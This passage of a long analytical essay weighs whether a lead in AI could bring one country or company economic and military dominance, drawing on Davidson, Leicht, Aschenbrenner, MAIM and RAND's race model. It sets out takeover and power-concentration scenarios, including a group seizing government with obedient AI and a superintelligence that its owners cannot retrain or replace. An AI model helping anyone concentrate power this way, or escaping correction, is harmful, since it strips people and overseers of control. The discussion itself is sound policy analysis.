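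The other half of the loop was also weak. When the researchers worsened Bing's results for some people who had been paid to use it, Bing's share fell by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. In the RAND model's terms, both β and ρ look small for search, though Allcott and colleagues describe their estimate of the value of data as more speculative than their other findings. *How Important are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* suggests that the effects could be larger for small companies. In its experiment, extra data on rare queries improved a small search engine's results, and rare queries made up 74% of the traffic.

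Google has kept about 90% of the world's search market. Allcott and colleagues found that most people prefer Google, but that many have never given Bing a proper try. A third of the Google users who accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks chose to keep using it afterwards. An AI company could similarly keep its customers for years through habit and default settings, even if their data did little to improve its models. That would be an ordinary first-mover advantage, and it would not grow by itself.

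AI may learn more from use than search engines do. A search engine mostly learns which links people prefer, while a coding model can learn from every step of a long task and from whether the finished program works. But nobody has published evidence of a β close to the flywheel's 0.9. At that value, a leader running twice as much AI would gain 87% in technology in a year from the extra use alone.

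### China's factories and robots

The strongest real-world case for the deployment loop concerns China. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, Luong (2026) argues that China benefits from two loops. In the digital loop, Chinese companies release open models, developers around the world adapt them, and the companies learn from the results. In the physical loop, factories use small AI models that cost little to run, and data from the factories improves the models. American chip controls do little to stop the physical loop because it does not need the most advanced chips.

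The digital loop is large. By the end of 2025, developers had published more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. But open models also help rivals. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor built its later model, Composer 2.5, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so an American company is learning from its users with the help of a Chinese model. In RAND's model, such sharing would make λx more negative, which would make a runaway lead by either country less likely.

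For the physical loop, Luong gives the example of a factory in Guangdong where AI inspects products using high-definition cameras. The system cut repair rates by 20% and saves more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year. This is good evidence that AI is useful in factories, but it would support the loop only if the factory's data had also led to a better model, and the example doesn't show that.

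China does not have a clear lead in deployment either. Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of people in China used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28.3% in the United States, though its data on China was weaker. American models received 93% of the world's visits to leading chatbot websites in August 2025. These figures miss most factory use, where China is probably strongest. But Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has described China's high-quality data as "fragmented and scattered", and Chinese law limits the sharing of personal data between companies.

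Robots would be the most valuable part of the physical loop because the internet contains so little data about handling objects. China shipped 14,400 humanoid robots in 2025, about 80% of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026). By the end of June 2026 it had also opened more than 70 training grounds, where robots practise tasks such as putting trays into microwaves and people in motion-capture suits demonstrate how to fold laundry.

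Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* reports complaints from robot makers that the data they buy varies in quality and that training grounds lack the complexity of real factories. Gasgoo's *Embodied AI Faces More Than Just a Data Shortage* (2026) reports that some people in the industry think the shortage of data is only the most visible problem.

The training grounds may still give China an advantage in robotics, but they substitute for the deployment loop. If humanoid robots were already doing much useful work, their makers could collect data from that work and would have less need to pay people to fold laundry in front of sensors.

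## Asking whether one country or company could outproduce the rest of the world

Sytsma's model has only one follower, but a country that wanted to dominate the world economy would have to outgrow all other countries combined. In 2025 Tom Davidson of Forethought asked whether the leader in AI could do this without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He thought superexponential growth, in which each doubling of output takes less time than the last, could eventually give the leader more than 99% of world output.

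Under Forethought's growth equation, the leader stays the same number of years ahead while its lead in output grows. An economy 50% larger than another is about 14 years ahead at 3% growth. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, so the larger economy is 128 times the size of the smaller one and produces over 99% of their combined output.

Trade makes it much harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading while other countries kept trading with one another, they would act as one economy three times its size and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson doubts that the United States could reach that share by bargaining, because other countries know that its share would shrink if it stopped trading with them.

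A bare majority of world output would not be much of a lead either. A bloc with 51% produces only 4% more than the rest of the world, which puts it about 16 months ahead at 3% annual growth. For a lead that short to bring its share to 99%, its output would have to double about every two and a half months. Davidson thinks growth that fast is possible in the long run.

### Britain's share of world output

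Davidson uses an analogy with Britain to argue that the United States could produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. American output is now a third of the rest of the world's. If it grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the ratio would be 8 to 3, giving the United States about 72% of the total. The same relative growth would raise China's share from 20% to two thirds.

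The economic historian Angus Maddison's table, *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D*, confirms the eightfold rise. But Britain's share had already grown two and a half times by 1700, decades before the first water-powered cotton mills. The result of the analogy depends heavily on the starting date:

| British record | Britain's share | Multiple | America's share, starting from 25% | America's share, starting from 15% |
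|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, 1500 to 1870 | 1.1% to 9.1% | 8.0 | 73% | 58% |
| Output, 1700 to 1870 | 2.9% to 9.1% | 3.2 | 51% | 36% |
| Output, 1820 to 1870 | 5.2% to 9.1% | 1.7 | 37% | 24% |
| Manufacturing, 1750 to 1880 | 1.9% to 22.9% | 12 | 80% | 68% |

The last column is there because Maddison adjusts for differences in prices between countries. With that adjustment, America's share today is closer to 15% than to 25%. The unadjusted figure is a better guide to what America can buy abroad, but the adjusted one is fairer to compare with Maddison's figure for Britain.

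The manufacturing figures, from Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, are the best evidence for Davidson's view, because Britain gained most in the sector that the new machines transformed, and AGI with capable robots might transform nearly every sector. But even in manufacturing, Britain had less than a quarter of the world total in 1880, and its share fell to 18.5% by 1900. By then the United States had 23.6%, and Germany's share had risen from 4.9% to 13.2% in 40 years. Britain's history shows that a technological leader can multiply its share of the world economy, but Britain never reached half.

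### Living without imports

No country makes everything it needs. Before the United States could produce advanced chips alone, it would have to work out for itself what ASML knows about lithography. Davidson imagines that the United States has more than half of world output and suddenly stops trading, and that output everywhere falls to a third of its former level. The United States would still have more than half of world output. It would recover in about 19 months if its output doubled every year, or in about seven weeks if its output doubled every month.

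Davidson thinks a government might accept that loss, or use the threat of it to win a trade deal that preserved its lead. It could also cut its ties gradually, so that output never fell.

His example assumes that both sides lose the same share of their output. If America started with 60% of the total and fell to a third of its former output, while the rest of the world fell only to half, the two sides would produce the same amount. The rest of the world might well lose less because it has more kinds of factory and more sources of raw materials, although America would have better AI to help it rebuild.

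### Factories in other countries

Davidson considers the spread of technology a more serious objection than the others. AI workers are most valuable when combined with human physical labor, machines and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. An American company could earn a lot by having its AI direct workers in a German factory to build better robots. But the robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation and German engineers could take them apart.

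The American government could forbid companies to sell robots abroad. But each sale would make America richer, and Chinese companies might take the customers if it did. A German buyer would pay for what the robots were worth to its own business, but not for what other German companies learned from them. American companies competing for customers would therefore keep making sales that reduced their country's share of world output.

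The location of the factories would matter less if Americans owned them. The output would count as German and Germany could tax it, but the profits would go to America. Kokotajlo compares this to the mines and railways that European colonisers built in Africa and India, which did little to increase the power of the people who lived there. If Germans owned the factories, a single American AI company could still charge them monopoly prices, whereas several might undercut one another until the factory owners kept most of the gains.

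Davidson can imagine two groups trying to stop the spread. One is a small group that has seized power in the United States and uses obedient AI to run the government. The other is an alliance of democracies that wants to outgrow authoritarian countries and extends the current controls on chips.

The United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5% of world output, by Davidson's figures. But if an alliance outgrew everyone else, a majority of its members could later break away and outgrow the rest. If 51 of 100 equal parties can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25, and parties who foresee this may refuse to form the alliance. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a single country would avoid the problem because its government could stop part of the economy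 from breaking away.

His alliance still looks fragile. America would have 25 of the bloc's 50.5 percentage points, just under half. If it grew slightly faster, it could drop its allies and outgrow them too, so they would have good reason to demand guarantees before joining.

### Claiming resources in space

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that could collect the rest might increase its output a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials. Davidson argues that this could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose better technology has given the leader 90% of world output. On Earth, the leader's technology would eventually reach its limits and the others would catch up. But if every country had meanwhile claimed resources in space in proportion to its output, the leader would own 90% of them, and would still own them after the others had matched its technology.

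Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could claim more than 90% of the solar system. The answer depends partly on how quickly the equipment for collecting energy could build more of itself. If two otherwise identical countries started six months apart and expanded until nothing was left to claim, the first would end up with 59% of the resources if the equipment doubled every year, and 98% if it doubled every month.

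One American company, SpaceX, has recently launched most of the mass that reaches orbit, so a country's share of activity in space can already be far larger than its share of economic output. But a claim to territory in space has value only if others respect it or the owner can defend it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to make such claims, and a follower that expected to lose everything would have a strong motive to interfere early.

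### A company with a trillion dollars of machines

A single company would start further from outproducing the rest of the world than a country would. In Davidson's scenario, the company first becomes the only developer with frontier AI, perhaps by automating its research before its rivals do and then buying most of the world's compute. It would then control nearly all of the world's intellectual labour, but it would still need to get machines before a rival built similar AI.

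World output is about $100 trillion a year, and Davidson puts the world's physical capital at four times that, or $400 trillion. No company could buy half of it, so Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of machines that can build more machines, and then keeps its monopoly for another nine months. If the machines double every month, they are worth $512 trillion at the end (1 × 2⁹), more than everyone else's capital combined.

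| Time to double | Company's capital after nine months | Time to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 9 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 26 months |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 9 years |

The result depends above all on the doubling time. If the company started with half as much capital, it would need only one more month to double once more. But if each doubling took two months, the company would finish with less than 6% of what everyone else had. The $400 trillion target may be too high, because it includes houses, which are of little use for making robots. Even if $100 trillion were enough, the machines would have to double about every six weeks.

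Finding the first trillion dollars is not absurd, given how much the largest American technology companies already spend on AI. Monthly doubling has no precedent in industry. Duckweed can double in a few days, so fast copying is physically possible, but duckweed needs only water, light and a few nutrients. A robot needs chips, motors and bearings, which come from different factories that would all have to double too.

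Davidson originally estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI, and he thought the company would probably not outproduce the rest of the world. He later decided that the nine months should start at the end of the software explosion, when the company's AI would be much better. This raised his estimate of the company's chances, though he still thought it would probably fail. He thought the most plausible version had a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and doublings that began at about a month and got faster. If each doubling took a month, six of them would bring the company's capital to only $16 trillion, so they would have to get much faster.

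The company would also need help from existing businesses, which could ask for a large share of the profits. ASML, for example, could refuse a poor offer and wait six months for a rival to develop similar AI. Kokotajlo thinks the company could buy ASML, hire away its staff or go directly to its suppliers. Davidson replies that reproducing ASML's work from its suppliers' parts would take months that the company could not spare.

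A company does have one advantage over a country because it can simply refuse any sale that would help others catch up. But its new industrial power would have obvious military uses, giving its own government another reason to step in.

### Economists who expect modest growth

Most economists do not expect growth fast enough for one country to outproduce the rest of the world. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. Their median forecast for American economic growth was 2.5% a year. They gave a 14% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI is as good as a highly competent chief executive and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Even in that scenario, their median forecast was 3.5%. Employees of AI companies also gave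 a median forecast of 2.5% across all scenarios.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a reasonable baseline. They are harder to dismiss as underrating AI, because they think an explosion in its abilities has already begun. They agree that standard theory allows much faster growth, but only if several things happen together. AI has to automate work quickly across the whole economy and speed up research enormously, people have to keep spending on the things it makes, companies have to find buyers and invest, and cyberattacks must not destroy too much of the gain. They have bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

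*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute in September, describes three scenarios that span a wider range. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to American growth by 2030. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's intellectual work by then and growth reaches 15% a year.

To reach half of world output from 25%, America would have to triple in size relative to everyone else. If the rest of the world kept growing by 3% a year, the forecasts would imply these dates:

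| American growth | Source of the figure | Time to reach half of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Economists' median forecast | Never |
| 3.5% | The same economists, if AI progress is rapid | About 230 years |
| 5% | Top of Moll and Imas's baseline | About 57 years |
| 15% | Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario | About 10 years |

These times favour the leader because they leave out other countries' use of AI. In all but the last row, rivals would have decades to build equally good AI.

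The economic case for slow growth rests largely on "weak links", tasks that improve slowly and hold back everything that depends on them. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews this research, including a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which such tasks slow growth even when AI can automate both production and research. It also describes a newer model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

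Davidson's argument begins once AI and robots can do both physical and intellectual work, which would leave few weak links. The economists are mostly forecasting the years before that. Their 3.5% forecast for a world where robots beat people at nearly every industrial task seems too low, unless businesses would take decades to install the robots.

### Adoption over decades

Some researchers do expect it to take that long. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually. In a presentation of the same name based on that work, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), arguing that the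 speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace more than progress in AI will.

The evidence so far fits this view. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues found that most American firms used AI lightly or not at all, although adoption was growing quickly. AI's effect on national productivity still looked small, and its recent improvement probably had earlier causes. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, so it offers little evidence about models released since.

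If adoption takes decades, the leader in AI will have a much smaller lead in output, and followers can get similar models while the leader's businesses are still reorganising. Slow adoption is therefore a strong objection to the idea that a country would outgrow the world simply by having better AI. It is a weaker objection to Davidson's company, which would build new factories around its AI rather than wait for old firms to change. The company would still need permits, power and customers.

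The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the gradual view "unless and until" there is a break such as AI that improves itself, which is what Davidson assumes. But Narayanan doubts that even then any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

### What countries without frontier AI could bargain with

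Countries other than the United States and China have almost no chance of being first to AGI, but they own many of the things a leader would need. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, advises them to build their strategy on what they own by finding a bottleneck, a sector that stands between progress in AI and its effects on the real world.

In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht gave the example of a cure for cancer. AI might design the drug, but someone would have to test it and build the plant to make it. Europe, Japan and South Korea are good at such work, and they also supply the lithography machines, memory and other equipment that American chips depend on. Leicht thinks the scarcest asset may be a factory where AI can change the production process, measure the result through sensors and try again. He expects such a factory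 to be almost as hard to build as the AI.

Slow production also reduces the value of a lead. Leicht points out that if a new material takes 24 months to reach the market, it hardly matters that the Americans discovered it a few months before the Europeans. As factories speed up, the same lead is worth more. If a product took two months to reach the market, a country four months ahead could be two product generations ahead.

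Leicht mainly proposes that countries trade computing power for access to AI models. A country would offer an AI company a site for a large data centre, ready within one or two years, and in return its businesses would get the same models as American businesses. He would rather countries made these deals with companies than with the US government, which brought food standards into talks over a technology agreement with Britain in December 2025. Companies with data centres abroad would also have a reason to lobby against limits on foreign access. He admits that equal access would be harder to get for governments and for the most sensitive uses.

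A group of countries could instead build its own frontier model. Leicht estimates that this would take about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and $500 billion over four years, and that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion. Together, the countries could afford this, but they would need American chips to compete with America, and he expects that they will not build one. A cheaper model that stayed four months behind would not help if the danger was that a four-month lead would keep growing in value.

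Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that these countries could even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. That would make them richer but also more dependent on whoever supplied the AI.

Davidson takes up the same problem in a 2026 article for Forethought. He hopes AI companies will keep only a small part of the wealth AI creates. He hopes most of it will go to the owners of factories, brands and expertise, most of whom are outside America. He thinks that if America refused its allies access to its AI, they should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. They might also demand a way to disable American data centres if America broke its promises.

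As a last resort, he suggests that the allies insist on a superintelligence trained to refuse any order to attack them or take away their sovereignty. America could still outgrow them but could not use its wealth to rule them. For this to work, America would have to be unable to retrain or replace the AI, which would mean giving the AI power permanently. The allies would also need a way to verify the arrangement.

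Leicht acknowledges that this leverage is uneven, because America could cut off most suppliers and suffer less than they would. The Netherlands, the home of ASML, is a rare exception. The suppliers' leverage would shrink once the leader's AI could help replace them. Factory owners might also sell too early. Leicht warns that American investors, including Jeff Bezos's company Prometheus, may see what foreign factories will be worth before the factories' home countries do, and he wants governments to screen the purchases.

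These countries would therefore get the best terms by bargaining before anyone has AGI, while the leader still needs what they make. Leicht expects their governments to realize this at least a few months too late.

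## Judging whether the lead would bring military dominance, and whether rivals could stop it

Countries can bargain over factories and chipmaking machines only if the leader cannot take them by force. The best-known argument that superior AI would win such a fight comes from Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argues that superintelligence would give its owner billions of automated scientists and engineers that could make a century of progress in military technology in under a decade. A country one to three years ahead would then face opponents whose weapons were decades out of date. He thinks even a few months' lead could be decisive if the intelligence explosion were fast enough.

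### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks.

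Under a conversion like Kokotajlo's, a two-year lead would match the coalition's if military progress ran 10 to 15 times as fast as usual. But the coalition's lead consisted of weapons it had already built in large numbers and crews who had trained with them. An AI might design a better aircraft in a week, but the leader would still have to build hundreds and learn to use them.

The coalition also bombed Iraq's forces for more than five weeks before the ground attack. The political scientist Stephen Biddle has argued that better weapons did so much damage partly because of Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions. Saddam Hussein also stayed in power for another 12 years after the defeat. The biggest problem with the comparison is that Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

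### Neutralising a rival's nuclear weapons

A nuclear-armed country deters attack mainly through its second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described three ways a country leading in AI might remove a rival's ability to do this. It could destroy all of the rival's weapons in a surprise attack, disable the systems the rival's government would use to order retaliation, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever survived.

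Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make it possible to disable a rival's nuclear deterrent. Lalwani and Winter-Levy doubt it, because missile submarines are quiet and have tens of millions of square miles of ocean to hide in, and mobile missiles move between hiding places on land. Governments also have spare command networks, and some of their bunkers are too deep for a nuclear weapon to destroy. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the captain to retaliate if the government no longer exists. Missile defences would have to pick out real warheads from large numbers of cheap decoys.

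The attacker would also have to succeed against nearly everything at once, because a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose that a rival has 100 submarines and mobile launchers in all:

| Chance of destroying each one | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number left |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |

The middle column assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If one AI system located all the targets, the attempts would tend to succeed or fail together. Complete success would then be more likely than the table shows, but so would a failure in which one deception saved dozens of launchers.

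Nobody could rehearse such an attack on the real targets. In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success, because thousands of untested steps would all have to work. He also objects to assuming that AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, since no policy could protect against such a system. He asks instead what AGI could not do, such as predict which of several plans a general would choose by privately tossing a coin. Many defensive measures are equally simple, so a country without AGI could use them.

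Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that cost has protected nuclear forces more than physics has. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender would lose a spending race. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would win it.

Pimpale's example needs a hundredfold fall in cost, but he forecasts only a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s. That would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Even a tenfold fall looks ambitious on his own figures for two rocket companies, which spend about half to two thirds of their money on research and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, manufacturing and launch costs would still have to fall by two thirds to four fifths for the total to fall tenfold. Pimpale expects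 some of that fall, because much of the price of specialised parts pays for research and testing.

A much richer leader could win without a cost advantage. If it had ten times the rival's income, it could afford to spend $10 million for every $1 million the rival spent. But building large missile defences takes years, and the rival would see it happening.

### Coercing a country that can still retaliate

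Fearon compares a war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak country can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. According to Winter-Levy, the United States and South Korea together have about a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea, yet can do little to coerce it on issues it cares about. That advantage is ten times the income gap that Sytsma treated as extreme in simulations.

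A leader might still gain a lot from being able to destroy most of a rival's weapons. Winter-Levy explains that most academics think a few surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack, whereas American policy has long aimed to limit the damage from retaliation. A president who expected to lose two cities might take risks in a crisis that he would not take if he expected to lose 20. The rival would know this and might give way on issues that did not threaten its survival.

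Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The Gulf War comparison fits the others much better, and their safety would depend largely on whether a nuclear power was willing to protect them.

### How quickly could a rival adapt?

Much of the disagreement about nuclear deterrence is about speed. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI creates new threats with how fast other countries adapt their forces. In parts of the Cold War, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter. A fast software explosion could leave rivals' forces vulnerable for much longer.

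The rival might not notice if an AI found its hidden launchers in intelligence the leader had already collected, because the search would leave no visible sign. Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that very fast progress could change their conclusion. Even then, they expect politics and bureaucracy to slow the leader, because a president would have to trust the AI enough to risk the country on it.

At anything like today's pace of military progress, a lead of four to eight months would be far too short to disarm a nuclear power. It would be long enough only if AI produced decades' worth of military progress in that time and the leader could use the results before the rival responded.

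A rival that feared losing its deterrent could be dangerous even if its fear was mistaken. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear-armed countries are more likely to use AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed when they are less confident that they could retaliate. They might also build more weapons or let junior officers launch them, which would make an accidental war more likely.

### The American nuclear monopoly

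The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from its first test, on 16 July 1945, until the first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts how much effort Americans put into predicting when this monopoly would end. The Soviet test surprised even those whose forecasts had been about right. In the summer of 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date.

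Spies helped shorten the American nuclear monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians such as David Holloway estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Spying could not save more time because the hardest part was getting enough uranium and building the plants to turn it into plutonium. A country that stole an AGI but lacked chips would be in a similar position.

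The United States did not turn its nuclear monopoly into dominance, partly because it had so few bombs. It had about two at the end of 1945, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Sandboxx reports that the Army Air Forces estimated in a 1945 study that destroying the Soviet war machine would take at least 39. By that estimate, the United States had enough bombs for only the last year or so of its monopoly. The B-36, the bomber that could carry them to almost any target, entered service in June 1948 but was not fully operational until 1951. The Soviet Union also had a large army in Europe, which could have advanced west in response to an attack.

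American leaders had other reasons for restraint. Winter-Levy says they thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. In 1946 they proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Some people wanted a harder line, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control.

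Having the bomb may have given the United States some influence without a war. The historian Gar Alperovitz argued that President Truman used it on Japan partly to impress the Soviet Union, a thesis that American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* considers overstated. But the bomb did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in June 1948, more than a year before the American monopoly ended.

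This history counts against the idea that sole possession of a powerful technology soon brings dominance. Faster research would not have helped the United States much, because it already had a working design and was short of plutonium and aircraft. A leader in AI could likewise be short of robots and missiles. But it might be able to use AI to speed up its own production and quietly sabotage its rivals. The bomb could not help the United States build factories, and the United States could not have used it to stop the Soviet programme without starting a war.

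### Bostrom's other time lags

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the atomic bomb with other strategic technologies to see how long the leading country usually had before another caught up. His examples include these:

| Technology | First country | Second country | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 9 months |
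| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | Under 1 month |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 years |

Some of the lags depend on how the milestone is defined, as the date of AGI does. The Soviet bomb of 1953 got only part of its energy from fusion, and the Soviet Union did not test a design like the American one until 1955. The first American in space did not orbit the Earth, and the first American who did went up ten months after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin.

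The present gap between American and Chinese AI is well within this range, and none of the leads in the table let its holder dominate the other superpower. But these leads are a poor guide to what a lead in AGI would be worth, because an AI can help to build its successor, whereas a satellite is of little help in designing the next one.

### Deterring a bid for dominance by sabotage

A follower could act before the leader's advantage was complete. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that countries would sabotage any rival that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, and that the threat of sabotage could keep everyone from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded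 the data company Scale AI.

Under MAIM, a country would threaten to disrupt a dangerous AI project before it was finished, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an enemy strikes. The disruption would start with covert interference and could escalate to physical attacks on data centres. To keep a limited attack from becoming a war, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want countries to agree on these steps in advance, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections.

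Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that AI projects are easy targets now because data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, most companies' security is poor, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few firms. Countries have also sabotaged dangerous projects before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's.

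Critics doubt that countries would know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, points out that spies can count chips and data centres more easily than they can detect a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials even though DeepSeek was not hiding its work especially well. A country might miss a real bid for superintelligence or attack a data centre that was only serving customers.

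Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as a red line. But companies are approaching it gradually, as Anthropic's figures on autonomous work show, and no government has said what share of such work would justify an attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that stable deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat, and that MAIM as proposed does not meet these conditions. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague lines can work. Nobody has taken down the US power grid, for example, even though the United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response.

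Even a clear red line could fail if autonomous research led to superintelligence within days or weeks, because a rival might not have time to detect it, decide what to do and act. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time at months to years. That fits the slower forecasts of a software explosion, but not the fastest ones.

The RAND analyst Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat to attack a rival's AI sites is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of them in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also fears that both sides would be so ready to strike that either might start a war over ambiguous evidence. He would rather have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence gathering, stay close to each other in AI capability and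 make their societies harder to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race for superintelligence would create most of these dangers anyway, and that agreed rules would reduce them.

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that governments often fail to act even against obvious threats. North Korea correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it from getting the bomb. He also asks what a few months of delay would achieve.

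Sabotage that delayed the leader by only six months would still erase a six-month lead, but if each side delayed the other by six months, the gap would stay the same. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects any such balance to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep making dangerous AI easier to build. Sabotage therefore seems more likely to allow time for an agreement than to prevent dominance permanently.

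### RAND's model of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, ask when two countries would agree to go slower. In their model for RAND, each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to develop AGI gets A, and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers dangers such as losing control of the AI, misuse and war. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance, x, of less than 50% of coming first.

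Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%:

| Choice | Expected payoff | If c is 10 | If c is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 each | 60 each |
| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 each | 20 each |
| One accelerates: the faster country gets | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 74 | 44 |
| One accelerates: the slower country gets | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 26 | −4 |

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 50 instead of 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each follow their own interest both end up worse off. When c is 40, a country should go slowly if it expects the other to do so, but it should still accelerate if it expects the other to accelerate, because it will lose c either way.

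The main result is that the race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while the other goes slowly, before subtracting the cost. In the example, this gain is 24. If the cost is higher than the gain, mutual restraint becomes stable, but each country has to trust that the other will hold back.

This result depends on whether a lead would last. If followers could soon copy AGI, coming second might be worth 80 instead of 20. The gain from accelerating would then fall from 24 to 6, and restraint could hold even if accelerating carried a cost of only 10. Governments that believe a lead would be permanent therefore have more reason to race, whether or not they are right.

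A commentary from the Lowy Institute argues that both countries will race even if they think disaster is likely, because the winner would gain supremacy. The model supports this argument if the prize is large enough compared with the risk, or if each side already expects the other to race. The model does not support the argument if both sides judge the danger greater than the gain and can check that the other is holding back.

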